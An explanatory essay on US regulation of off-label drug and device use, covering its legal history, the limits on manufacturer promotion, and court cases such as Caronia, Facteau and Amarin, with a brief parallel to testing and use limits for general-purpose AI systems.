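# Off-label use of drugs and medical devices as a precedent for limits on the use of AI systems

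## What approval for a stated use covers

Off-label use is the use of an approved drug or medical device for a condition, patient group, dose or route that its label does not cover. The practice is lawful in the United States and many other countries. It is also common. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a briefing for the US Congress, cites estimates ranging from 12% to 38% of the prescriptions that office-based doctors write. A doctor who prescribes off-label usually breaks no rule, but a manufacturer that urges doctors to do so can face prosecution.

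That split follows from what approval means. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, judges whether a product does more good than harm for a particular use, not whether it is good in general. It regulates the sale of products, while the states license and supervise doctors. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem, because they can thoroughly test a system for only some of the ways people will use it.

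### How approval came to attach to a use

The first federal drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, banned adulterated and misbranded drugs but required no evidence before sale. The government had to prove a label false after the product was on sale. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how badly this worked. After officials seized a worthless cancer treatment in 1910, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover false claims of effectiveness. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only where the government could show intent to defraud. A jury later found for a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes, even though the government showed the court the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

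The deadlock ended after a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a chemical relative of antifreeze and killed 107 people, many of them children. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, still the governing statute, required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they marketed it. The review was limited by later standards. Manufacturers did not have to show that the drug worked, and approval was automatic if the FDA did not act on an application within a set time.

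The requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962, after thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused thousands of birth defects in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the US market. The publicity led Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices and advertising. Under the amendments, a firm had to supply substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that its drug was effective for its intended use. The FDA also had to approve each application expressly, whereas before an application could take effect if the agency didn't object.

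The 1962 change matters more for off-label use than the 1938 one because it required proof of effectiveness, and a drug is effective only against a particular condition, in some group of people, at some dose. Each approval therefore had to name a use, and a trial for one use might provide little evidence about another. Safety also came to depend on the use. The FDA's guide for patients, *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, explains that a "safe" drug may still have side effects, and that the word means the benefits for a particular use outweigh the risks. Side effects that are acceptable in a cancer treatment would rule out the same drug as a headache remedy.

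### Devices and the 510(k) route

Until the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, there was no general system for reviewing medical devices before sale. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk and created two main routes to market. In *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, Tarver (2026) traces the law to a government study group, the Cooper Committee, and to alarm over injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device.

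Premarket approval resembles drug approval in that the company must show that the device is safe and effective for its intended uses. The second route, 510(k) clearance, is named after a section of the Act. The company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. FDA guidance lists the same intended use as a condition of equivalence, but the technology may differ. In a passage quoted in the FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the House committee that reported the 1976 bill said it did not want equivalence to mean identity.

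Most devices that need review take this second route. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put the share at 98%, with about 2% going through premarket approval or a variant of it for rare conditions. For most reviewed devices, then, the assurance behind a stated use is a comparison with an older product for that use, which need not involve a new clinical trial. The rule also gives companies a reason to avoid claiming new uses, even if they expect doctors to find some later, because a firm that claims a new use may lose its predicate and, with it, the cheaper route.

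### Label, indication and intended use

An indication is a disease, condition or patient group for which a regulator has approved a product. The label is the approved text that states the indications, dose, warnings and instructions. Bodie lists its required headings, which include use in specific populations, drug interactions, overdosage and clinical studies. The FDA must approve the label, which the company bases on the data in its application.

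Use can depart from the label in several ways:

- in condition, when a doctor prescribes gabapentin, a drug for epileptic seizures and the nerve pain that follows shingles, for hot flashes;
- in age, when a child receives a drug that the company tested only in adults;
- in dose, when a patient takes two tablets a day of a drug approved at one;
- in route, when a nurse passes a temperature probe through the nose although the instructions specify the mouth or rectum.

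The last example comes from the UK regulator, the MHRA, whose *Off-label use of a medical device* records that the patient had a significant nosebleed. A use can also depart from the approved one in duration, as when patients spend years on a drug that its maker tested for eight weeks.

When a use is missing from the label, the FDA has not found it safe and effective, often because nobody has asked the agency to review that use. A contraindication is different because the label warns against the use. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, therefore distinguishes prescribing against a known contraindication from off-label use.

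A product's intended use is the use for which the law considers the seller to be offering it, based on the seller's claims and conduct. (EU and UK law use the phrase "intended purpose".) The FDA's *Citizen Petition Regarding the Food and Drug Administration's Policy on Promotion* (1994) reproduces the regulation then in force, which based intended use on the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling. Officials could infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken statements or the circumstances of distribution. The regulation originated in a 1950 case, *Alberty Food Products*, in which a company had suggested uses for its product in newspaper advertisements but not on the label. A federal appeals court held the product misbranded because a label cannot give adequate directions for use if it omits what the product is for.

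A company can therefore create a new intended use by talking about it. If the approved label has no directions for that use, the product is misbranded, even though the product and its packaging are unchanged. It has been harder to settle how much a company's knowledge alone should count. The 1994 wording allowed officials to infer intent if a company knew that people were offering and using its product for an unlabelled purpose, and most drug companies know roughly how doctors use their drugs. The FDA has since amended the text. The Pink Sheet's *Off-Label Use* reported a proposed version under which knowledge of an unapproved use would not determine intended use on its own.

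### Why the limit binds the seller and not the doctor

By 1972, off-label prescribing of some drugs had become so common that doctors had begun to worry about their legal position. The FDA responded with a two-part argument in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (1972), the US government's official journal.

The first was about timing. The Act's new-drug provisions forbid shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, and they apply at the moment of shipment. In 1946 an appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover violations committed after shipment, while goods were held for sale. Congress closed that gap in 1948 for adulteration and misbranding but left the new-drug provisions as they were. So if a drug leaves the factory with its approved label, and neither the sender nor the recipient intends an unapproved use, the company has complied. Once the drug is in a local pharmacy, a doctor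 may change the dose or other conditions of use without telling the FDA. By the same logic, a doctor who ordered a drug from another state for an unapproved use would first have to file a research plan.

The second part was about what Congress had wanted. In the debates before both the 1938 and the 1962 laws, members had repeatedly said they did not intend to let the FDA interfere in medical practice. They left bad prescribing to malpractice suits. The FDA added that the label could be evidence of proper practice in such a suit but would not decide the case.

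The FDA still considered itself obliged to investigate and act when an unapproved use became widespread or dangerous. It could require a warning on the label, make the company gather data or sponsor trials, add the use to the label if the evidence was good, confine distribution to hospital pharmacies or suitably qualified doctors, or revoke approval. All these measures work through the product and its maker. Restricting who may prescribe comes closest to regulating doctors, but it too would be a condition on the drug. The FDA repeated its basic position in a 1982 bulletin to doctors, adding that unlabelled uses could be "appropriate and rational" and that valid new uses often begin with chance observations in practice.

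Congress wrote the rule for devices into statute in 1997. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), section 396 of title 21, nothing in the Act may "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device for any condition. This practice-of-medicine exemption, as lawyers call it, applies only within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The section also preserves the FDA's existing powers over the sale, distribution and labelling of devices, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses. The exemption does not cover drugs, for which the doctor's freedom rests on the structure of the 1938 Act and the FDA's long-standing reading of it.

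A dispute over electric shock devices tested how far the exemption went. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center used the devices on patients to stop severe self-injury and aggression, and in 2020 the FDA banned them for that purpose only. A federal appeals court threw out the ban a year later. It held that the agency had no authority to ban a particular use of an approved device, according to Hall Render's *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates FDA Ban on Particular Use* (2021). Congress changed the law in 2022 to let the agency ban a device for one or more intended uses, according to the FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States*. A device under such a ban no longer counts as legally marketed. The FDA proposed the ban again in 2024, without including similar devices used for other purposes, such as quitting smoking. The final rule was still pending in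 May 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026). Congress can therefore limit doctors' freedom to use a device for particular purposes, though the FDA has been working on this one ban for more than six years.

Other countries have similar rules. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act does not regulate clinical practice, according to the TGA's *Understanding regulation of off-label use of medical devices*. Sellers may not advertise an unapproved use, even to health professionals, but they may supply information about one if a treating clinician asks. British guidance places more responsibility on users, who depart from a device's instructions at their own risk, may be liable for injuries, and must tell the patient that they are doing so.

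### Why labels cover fewer uses than products can serve

To add an indication, a company files a supplemental application, normally backed by new clinical trials. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, says this is uncommon because the trials are long and expensive, they may fail, and the drug is already on sale.

Suppose a drug has two years of patent protection left and a trial for a second disease would take three. Generic copies will arrive before the new use reaches the label. Since 1984, generic makers have been able to win approval without repeating the original trials. The law gives the company a period of exclusive rights over a newly approved use, but doctors can prescribe the cheaper generic off-label for that use, so the exclusivity may be worth less than it appears. A generic maker has even less reason to pay for the trial, since its competitors would share in any extra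 demand.

A company's incentive to seek approval is no stronger when doctors already prescribe the drug for the second disease. The company would gain the right to advertise a use that already produces sales, but it could lose those sales if the trials failed. Bodie notes that companies rarely study well-established uses, and that the trials also become harder to run. Patients who can get the drug from their own doctor may not want to risk a placebo, and independent researchers struggle to find funding. Companies do have some reason to seek approval, because a rival that wins it for the same use could take the market.

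Price can also keep a use off the label. Many eye specialists treat macular degeneration, a cause of blindness, with the cancer drug Avastin. Avastin's manufacturer sought approval for Lucentis, a closely related and much more expensive drug, as a treatment for the disease, and Avastin's use in the eye stayed off-label.

Congress has tried to shift these incentives. A 1983 law offers companies tax credits and seven years of exclusivity for rare-disease drugs. A 1997 law gives companies six extra months of exclusivity if they study their drugs in children, and the extension covers every indication, including those for adults. The reward is large for such a small market, which suggests that sales to children alone would have justified little research. In 2003 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to require paediatric studies.

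The gap between labelled and accepted uses remains wide in places. In a 2018 comparison that Bodie reports, Shea and colleagues checked the labels of 43 cancer drugs against an expert compendium that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses in deciding what to pay for. Of the 451 uses the compendium accepted, 56% were off-label, and the researchers judged 91% of those to be well accepted. Cancer is a favourable case because it is intensely researched and its expert guidance is regularly updated. In other fields, an off-label use may rest only on habit, and a doctor can't tell from the label which off-label uses are well supported.

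### The parallel with AI systems

Much the same is true of a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many tasks, including ones its provider never tested or named. A developer can test whether its system is safe for summarising hospital notes by running it on hospital notes and having doctors check the results. Showing that the system is safe for everything a customer might ask of it is a far larger job, and may never be finished. Narrow assurance, which is evidence that an AI system is safe or effective for a stated set of uses only, takes less work. Relying on it is safe only if use stays within that set. A use limit is any rule, contract, label or technical barrier that serves to keep use there. Leakage is the use that falls outside the limit, measured where possible as a share of all use. If a developer tests ten uses carefully and a third of what people do with the system falls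 outside them, the developer has no direct evidence about that third.

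## The case for restricting the seller and leaving the doctor free

The FDA gives two reasons for restricting companies rather than doctors. Doctors need room to treat patients whose needs no label covers, and a company that could advertise unproved uses would have little reason to prove them. The agency made the case at length in *Public Health Interests and First Amendment Considerations Related to Manufacturer Communications* (2017), a memorandum it wrote after a two-day public hearing in November 2016 and updated with an addendum in January 2025.

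### Why doctors get latitude and sellers do not

Approval is based on evidence about a population, but an individual patient may differ from the people in the trials, may have tried every approved treatment without success, or may have a disease that has no approved treatment. The FDA calls doctors' freedom to use products off-label a "critical safety valve" for such patients.

A seller is in a different position because it profits from a use whether or not the product works. The memorandum cites the debates of 1962, when a Senate committee asked why a company should have to prove its drug's first claim, that it relieves headaches, but not a later claim that it cures acne. Without proof for each claim, the committee expected companies to win approval for something modest, after which "the sky would be the limit". Acting after the fact had not worked well, as the FDA had used its seizure powers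 against no more than two or three prescription drugs in two dozen years.

After the 1962 law passed, the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review 16,500 uses that companies had claimed for 4,000 drugs. The reviewers found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 of the drugs worked for everything their makers claimed. Companies had made these claims while federal law restricted false advertising. The figures cover all claims, including those for a drug's main use, so they support requiring proof of effectiveness in general, and only indirectly support policing later uses.

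In the memorandum, the FDA also argues that the company should pay to find out whether its drug works for a new use. Suppose a small early study suggests that a heart drug prevents migraine. A sales representative can describe the study truthfully, and for years nobody will know whether the drug works. If the government had to prove the claim false before it could act, someone would first have to run a trial to settle the question. Review before marketing makes the company pay for that trial, and the FDA doubts that anyone else has the money or the motive to do so.

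Doctors can't easily do the checking themselves. FDA reviewers specialise in fields such as toxicology and statistics, and they can inspect the underlying trial records. Doctors mostly see published papers, and the results of failed trials often go unpublished. The FDA cites an estimate that keeping up with the literature relevant to primary care would take 627.5 of the roughly 730 hours in a month.

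### How promotion becomes an offence

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not list off-label promotion as a crime. Prosecutors reach it in steps:

1. The company's claims or sales practices show that it is offering the product for a new use. The FDA's example is charcoal, which is outside its jurisdiction when sold as fuel but is a drug when sold to treat poisoning.
2. The approved label lacks adequate directions for that use, and the company cannot add them without the FDA's agreement, so the product is misbranded.
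3. Shipping a misbranded product across state lines is the offence.

The offence is a misdemeanour even if the seller meant no harm, as Judge Lipez explained in *United States v. Facteau* (2023), a federal appeals case about a sinus device. It becomes a felony if the seller intended to defraud or mislead.

Prosecutors can also argue that the product lacks the clearance it needs for the new use. A company with a 510(k)-cleared device must notify the FDA again before marketing it for a use that amounts to a "major change or modification". If it doesn't, the device is adulterated and misbranded, whatever its label contains.

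The government argues that a company's statements are evidence of the offence rather than the offence itself. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court was not persuaded that prosecutors had kept to that distinction. The case bears on the free-speech objections to the rule.

The intended-use regulations determine what else counts as evidence, including a company's knowledge of what doctors do. Skadden's *FDA Publications Double Down on Agency's Ability to Prohibit Off-Label Communications* (2017) describes an amendment the FDA issued in January 2017. Under it, knowledge alone would not be enough to show that a company intended an unapproved use, but the company would be held responsible if the "totality of the evidence" showed that it did. Companies objected to the breadth of that phrase, and the amendment never took effect.

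The FDA revised its definition of intended use in August 2021. Under the current text, a company does not intend an unapproved use solely because it knows that doctors prescribe the product for it. That knowledge still counts alongside other evidence, and the regulation now lists a product's design or composition as one kind of evidence. A company may therefore keep selling a product after learning that most of its sales come from an unapproved use. If it also trains its sales staff to bring up that use, its knowledge becomes part of the evidence that it intends the use.

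### The channels left open

The FDA allows companies some communication about unapproved uses. They may present truthful findings in the scientific sessions of medical conferences and support continuing education for doctors. They may also answer questions they did not prompt. In a 2011 draft guidance, the FDA asks that these answers be truthful, balanced, non-promotional and confined to the question. It had not finalised the guidance as of January 2025.

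In the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, Congress let companies send doctors journal articles about unapproved uses if they gave the FDA the material 60 days in advance and, in most cases, committed to seeking approval for the use. The provision expired in 2006, and the FDA's replacement guidance of 2009 dropped both conditions. The agency proposed revisions in 2014 and 2023 and issued a final version in January 2025.

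That version, the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), covers material that a company sends on its own initiative to professionals who prescribe or administer its products. The company may send journal articles, clinical practice guidelines, textbooks and pages from digital reference services. It may add its own presentation if it also supplies the publication. If the company meets these terms, the FDA says it will not treat the communication as evidence of a new intended use, either "standing alone" or combined with the company's knowledge that doctors already use the product that way.

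The study behind a publication must be scientifically sound. The FDA regards randomised, double-blind trials as the most rigorous, but it also accepts cohort studies, trials without a comparison group and observational research. For devices, well-documented case histories, bench studies or animal studies may be enough. A company should not send a publication whose conclusions later work has refuted. The FDA's example is the belief that suppressing minor heart-rhythm disturbances after a heart attack would save lives. A controlled trial found that patients who took drugs to suppress them died at about two and a half times the rate of patients who did not.

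With each communication, the company should provide:

- a statement that the FDA has not approved the use and that its safety and effectiveness have not been established;
- the approved uses, the current label, its contraindications and any warnings about the unapproved use;
- any serious or fatal risks relevant to the use that appear on the label or that the company knows of, and the goals of any REMS, an FDA safety programme that can restrict how pharmacies dispense a drug;
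- the names of authors or editors who worked for the company or took money from it;
- the study's design, results and limitations, and any sound studies that reached a conflicting conclusion, if the publication omits them.

Companies must also keep this material apart from ordinary advertising. The FDA recommends a separate area of a conference booth, a separate email and a separate web page, with no direct link from the promotional page. The policy doesn't protect company presentations that use celebrity endorsements, jingles, gifts or emotional appeals, such as a picture of "a basket of puppies". The FDA reasons that a company using such techniques is trying to persuade doctors to adopt the off-label use, which is good evidence that the company intends that use.

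The FDA's notice announcing the final text said the agency had added a glossary and a section setting out the policy to the 2023 draft, given more detail and examples on suitable publications, and clarified how companies should present the material. It had also extended the advice on company presentations to all the permitted kinds of publication. The draft had asked for studies to be clinically relevant as well as scientifically sound, but the final version dropped relevance as a separate test. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte saw a loosening, as the title of its *FDA Relaxes Critical Positions on Use of Scientific Information in Off-Label Communications* (2025) indicates.

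The guidance is final but not yet in effect. Its disclosure provisions need clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and in March 2026 the FDA's website still described the document as "not for current implementation".

In June 2026 the FDA also issued draft guidance on what companies may tell insurers and the committees that choose which drugs to cover, as Cooley's *What Can You Tell Payors Preapproval?* (2026) reports. The draft implements the Pre-approval Information Exchange Act of 2022 and would replace guidance from 2018. Cooley does not consider it a wholesale overhaul. Industry groups have asked for more clarity and flexibility, according to RAPS's *Industry groups seek clarity, flexibility in manufacturer-payor communications guidance*. The draft does not change the rules on communication with prescribing doctors.

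### United States v. Facteau

The sinus device case shows how a company can exploit these channels and how a court can respond. In 2006 Acclarent, a maker of devices for ear, nose and throat surgeons, set out to develop a product that would deliver the steroid Kenalog-40 to the ethmoid sinuses for 14 days. The result was the Stratus, a small balloon with tiny holes sized to let the thick steroid seep out slowly.

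Acclarent told the FDA that the device was a spacer to hold a sinus open after surgery, which the surgeon would fill with saline. The agency cleared it for that use in September 2006. Saline is much thinner than the steroid, and it ran straight out of the holes. In 2007 the company asked to add "other therapeutic agent" to the instructions, and the FDA refused without a new notification. Acclarent concluded that it would need clinical studies. The company had to halt one study in December 2007, when the FDA found that the study posed a significant risk to patients, and another in July 2009, after reports of adverse events. It never completed a study or applied for the steroid use.

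By then the device was on sale. At the conference where Acclarent launched it nationally in 2008, the company divided its booth into an American side and an international side. Representatives on the American side did not discuss the steroid. They sent surgeons who asked about uses to the international side, where colleagues told them about it. The company also trained its sales force to ask "probing" questions that would lead surgeons to raise the steroid themselves. The defence argued that this training kept the representatives within the FDA's policy on unsolicited questions. Sales came to $33.5 million between 2008 and 2011, and the surgeons who bought the device mostly used it to deliver a drug.

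In 2016 a jury convicted William Facteau, the chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, the head of sales, of ten misdemeanours. It acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud and found no intent to defraud or mislead. It also found that the government had not proved inadequate directions, the usual basis for a misbranding charge, so the misbranding convictions rested on the missing notification. The trial judge, Burroughs, called the issues "challenging" in *United States v. Facteau* and did not uphold the verdict until 2020. She fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

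On appeal, the two men argued that the jury should not have considered truthful promotional statements as evidence of intended use, but the First Circuit rejected the argument in December 2023. Judge Lipez relied on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's words to prove a racial motive for an assault. The First Amendment does not prevent the use of speech as evidence of intent. Lipez noted that the prosecution in *Caronia* had relied on a salesman's statements alone. In this case the jury also had the design of the holes and the company's internal plans, and the trial judge had told jurors that they could not convict solely on truthful statements.

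Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms Convictions of Former Acclarent Executives Related to Off-Label Promotion* (2023) calls the decision the most significant on off-label speech in nearly a decade. It disappointed the Washington Legal Foundation, which had urged reversal. The foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) stresses that the jury had found no false or misleading statements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also sought reversal, and its case page, *United States v. Fabian*, lists no event after the decision.

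The ruling helps the government most where the product's design is evidence that the company intended the unapproved use, as the holes in the Stratus were. An epilepsy pill looks the same whether a company hopes to sell it for seizures or for migraine. Prosecutors in a case about such a pill would have to rely more on internal documents and on what sales representatives said, which would make the case more like *Caronia*.

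### Whether the rule gets trials run

The incentive argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In the memorandum, the FDA supports it with legislative history and the views of doctors and legal scholars. The agency does not measure how many trials companies have run because they could not otherwise advertise.

A ban on advertising unapproved uses should do more to encourage trials when doctors don't already prescribe the drug widely for the new use. Suppose a trial costs $40 million and has an even chance of success, and the right to advertise the new use would add $150 million in profit. The expected gain, net of the trial's cost, is $35 million, so the company runs the trial. If it could advertise without approval, it would do better to skip the trial and save the $40 million. Now suppose doctors already prescribe the drug widely for the new use, so that advertising would add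 only $50 million and a failed trial would wipe out $60 million of existing profit. The trial now has an expected loss of $45 million, and the company won't run it even with the ban fully in force.

The ban should therefore give companies the most incentive to study uses that doctors have not yet adopted, on products with years of patent protection left. It gives them little incentive to study established uses or old generics, where patients may most need the evidence. Removing the ban would weaken the incentive to study new uses of patented products without creating one for established uses or old generics.

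Acclarent's conduct fits this only partly. The company began studies to support an application, and reports of adverse events stopped the second study. But it started selling the device in 2008, before completing a study, and its revenue from the device reached $33.5 million by 2011.

The permitted channels also reduce the value of approval. Under the 1997 statute, a company that wanted to circulate an article usually had to commit to seeking approval. Under the 2025 guidance, it can circulate an observational study without ever running a trial. The FDA notes in the same document that more than 95% of new drug development efforts fail, so early results are a poor guide to what will work. The guidance bans advertising techniques in these presentations because, the agency argues, they would leave little to separate the presentations from promotion and give companies less reason to seek approval.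 But that boundary concerns presentation more than strength of evidence. A slide deck about a large randomised trial falls outside the policy if it uses advertising techniques, even though a plain deck about an observational study falls within it.

Companies could use this channel often. For its paperwork estimate, the FDA assumed that 747 drug companies and 261 device companies would each send 30 such communications a year, or about 30,000 in all. Actual use may be quite different.

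### What the rule leaves alone

The rule applies to sellers, so it largely doesn't cover uses that spread without a seller's help. A cheap generic, for example, may have no one promoting it. Doctors learn from colleagues, conferences and professional guidelines, and none of these creates a new intended use unless someone is acting for the company. The 2021 regulation makes explicit that a company does not create a new intended use merely by knowing that the off-label use is growing.

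The rule also does not govern the doctor's judgement, whether the evidence for a use is strong or absent. An unapproved use has no FDA-reviewed directions, so the doctor may have to work out the dose and precautions from other sources. Someone who takes a drug for an unapproved use in a trial must generally give informed consent to the experiment, but the same protections do not routinely apply when a doctor prescribes it for that use in ordinary care. At the 2016 hearing, several patients who had suffered adverse events told the FDA that they had not known the use was unapproved and that knowing would have affected their decision.

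Congress has made some exceptions. The drug laws restrict the distribution of human growth hormone for unapproved uses, and vets may give an animal a drug outside its label only under conditions set by statute. Doctors treating people face no comparable general rule.

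## The case for letting truthful information flow

Some off-label uses are the best treatment a patient can get, and the company that makes the product may know more about such a use than anyone else. For these reasons, people who want looser limits on company speech argue that doctors, who may lawfully prescribe a drug off-label and will do so anyway, should hear whatever true information exists, including the company's.

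### Off-label use as good medicine

A cancer drug approved for one type of tumour may work against others, and a patient may not live long enough to see the label updated. In *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015), a ruling of the federal trial court in Manhattan, Judge Paul Engelmayer gives the example of Gemzar, which the FDA had approved for four cancers and Medicare was paying for in a dozen others.

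Children often have no labelled option because testing drugs on them is difficult. In 2014 fewer than half of approved drugs had labelling specific to children. A doctor who kept strictly to the label could not have given children morphine for pain. Engelmayer cites a 2012 article by Christopher Wittich noting that the FDA had never approved it for that use, although hospitals used it extensively.

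*On-Label or Off-Label* (Verbaanderd, Rooman and colleagues, 2020) reports that about one in five medicines with "orphan" status, a category for rare diseases, is an established drug with a new use. Thalidomide, which caused the birth defects that led to the 1962 law, now treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Approving an old drug for a new use does not always help patients. Doctors had long used a cheap gallstone drug, chenodeoxycholic acid, off-label for a rare inherited metabolic disorder. After the drug won European approval for that disorder in 2017, its seller charged a much higher price, and several EU countries did not reimburse it.

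Off-label use can also drive innovation. Doctors try an old drug on a new problem, researchers follow up the promising results, and the label changes last, if at all. Verbaanderd and colleagues describe a database of more than 280 non-cancer medicines that might work against cancer. About 70 were in late-stage trials, and non-commercial sponsors ran more than 95% of those trials. This is good evidence for leaving doctors and researchers free to experiment, but weaker evidence for letting companies promote the results, since companies ran so few of the trials.

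### Why the company should be allowed to speak

The argument for company speech also depends on the company having useful information that doctors lack. The company has usually run the main trials, and it collects reports of side effects. Its audience is trained to judge medical evidence. Professors and other doctors can already recommend off-label uses freely, so the rule restricts only the company, which has the most data.

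The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law group, has pressed this view in court since 1994. The legal scholars Coleen Klasmeier and Martin Redish have defended it on free-speech grounds. Four doctors joined the drug company Amarin as plaintiffs in its suit because they wanted to hear what it had to say. The industry groups PhRMA and BIO have published principles for sharing truthful information about medicines. In January 2025 the FDA rejected relying on industry principles, which it considered not specific enough, according to Ropes & Gray (2025).

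### The early rulings

US courts give advertising less protection than political speech. They usually apply a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a Supreme Court case about an electricity company's advertisements. As Judge Denny Chin sets it out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Caronia*, a restriction on commercial speech must pass four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects the speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading.
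2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest to a material degree.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

The government has the burden of justifying the restriction.

*Washington Legal Foundation v. Friedman* (1998) applied this test to off-label information. According to FindLaw's *FDAMA Provision Restricting Dissemination of "Off-Label Information" Held Unconstitutional*, FDA guidance documents had restricted companies from sponsoring medical education about unapproved uses and from distributing textbooks and journal articles that discussed them. The FDA argued that the First Amendment did not protect the material because it proposed an illegal transaction. Judge Royce Lamberth disagreed, since doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label. He accepted that the government had a substantial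 interest in getting companies to seek approval for new uses, but found the restrictions broader than that interest required. In 1999 he also struck down the 1997 statute that let companies circulate articles only on certain conditions.

Lamberth's rulings protected companies' right to distribute independent publications and sponsor education. They did not protect false material, and companies still had to disclose their financial interest and that the use was unapproved, according to The Gray Sheet's *Off-Label Dissemination Still Must Disclose Interest, Unapproved Status*. On appeal, the FDA said that the statute and guidance only described conduct it would not hold against a company. The foundation agreed that this removed its general objection, and in 2000 the appeals court vacated Lamberth's constitutional rulings. Hogan Lovells (2001) observed that the core issue was still unresolved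 after six years of litigation.

The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). Pharmacists sometimes mix, or compound, a drug for an individual patient. Congress had exempted compounded drugs from FDA approval on condition that pharmacies did not advertise specific ones. The government argued that advertising was a fair proxy for large-scale manufacturing. The Court agreed that protecting the approval process was important, but said the government could have restricted manufacturing directly, for example by capping quantities or banning wholesale supply. The ruling protected truthful advertising of compounded drugs but left the government free to regulate how pharmacies make and supply them, and to punish false advertising.

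*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribes for marketing without the doctor's consent. Researchers and others could use the records freely. The Supreme Court held that drug marketing is protected speech and that Vermont had singled out both a message and a group of speakers. The law failed even the *Central Hudson* test, the more lenient standard for limits on commercial speech. But Vermont had not argued that its law would prevent misleading speech, so the ruling didn't protect such speech. The Court also repeated that laws aimed at conduct may restrict speech incidentally, as when a ban on racial discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

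### United States v. Caronia

Xyrem is a powerful sedative whose active ingredient, GHB, is known as a date-rape drug. The FDA approved Xyrem for certain patients with narcolepsy, required the agency's most serious type of warning, and allowed only one pharmacy, in Missouri, to distribute it nationally.

Alfred Caronia sold the drug for Orphan Medical. In October 2005 he told a doctor that it could be used for fibromyalgia, chronic pain and other unapproved conditions, and suggested diagnosis codes to list for insurance. The doctor was cooperating with the government, which recorded the conversation. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and a $25 charge.

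The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned Caronia's conviction in December 2012. The government said it had used his words only as evidence of the drug's intended use. Judge Chin, writing for the majority, found that prosecutors had not made that argument in their closing speeches. They had mentioned his off-label promotion more than forty times, and the trial judge had told jurors that such promotion was not allowed. The majority concluded that the government had prosecuted Caronia for his speech.

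The majority then applied *Central Hudson*. It accepted that the government had substantial interests in drug safety and the approval process, but held that banning promotion did not directly advance them, because doctors could still prescribe drugs off-label and people outside the drug companies could still recommend such uses. It also found the ban broader than necessary, because the government could instead require disclaimers, sort off-label uses into safety tiers, make companies list every intended use when they first apply for approval, cap off-label prescriptions, or prohibit a dangerous use altogether. The majority found that the government had offered no support for its claim that these alternatives were unworkable.

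The court left the misbranding law in place but, to avoid the constitutional problem, interpreted it as not criminalising truthful promotion of a lawful off-label use of an approved drug. Companies and their staff can still face prosecution for false or misleading promotion, and the ruling doesn't protect promotion of a use that is itself illegal. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction on First Amendment Grounds* noted that the court had not settled whether prosecutors could use speech solely as evidence of intended use, and had not addressed felony misbranding. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

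### Amarin v. FDA

Amarin's drug Vascepa is a purified omega-3 fatty acid found in fish oil. The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The company also wanted approval for people who took statins but still had moderately high levels. It agreed with the FDA on the design of a 12-week trial called ANCHOR. The trial met its targets, and triglycerides fell by 21.5% relative to placebo.

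Meanwhile, trials of other drugs that lower triglycerides had found no reduction in cardiovascular events such as heart attacks. The FDA withdrew from the agreement and, in April 2015, refused approval until Amarin could show that Vascepa itself reduced such events. It also warned that marketing the drug for the new use might be misbranding. More than half of Vascepa prescriptions were already for these patients. Amarin could not share with these patients' doctors a heart-disease claim that the FDA allowed makers of chemically similar supplements to print on consumer packaging.

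Amarin sued ten days later. The FDA offered to tolerate some of Amarin's communications, but reserved the right to prosecute if the company raised the off-label use with doctors on its own initiative. The agency argued that *Caronia* depended on how prosecutors had run that trial. Judge Engelmayer rejected this reading and held that truthful and non-misleading speech could not be the act that makes a company guilty of misbranding, even if a sales representative started the conversation.

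He then examined Amarin's proposed statements almost line by line. He changed "benefit" to "benefit, if any" in a sentence about the uncertain value of lowering triglycerides. He refused to endorse a sentence about favourable treatment guidelines, because it sounded like advocacy and the FDA disputed its accuracy. In his ruling, he assumed that Amarin would tell doctors about the disappointing trials of other drugs. He allowed the heart-disease claim if Amarin added that Vascepa should not replace a healthy diet or statins.

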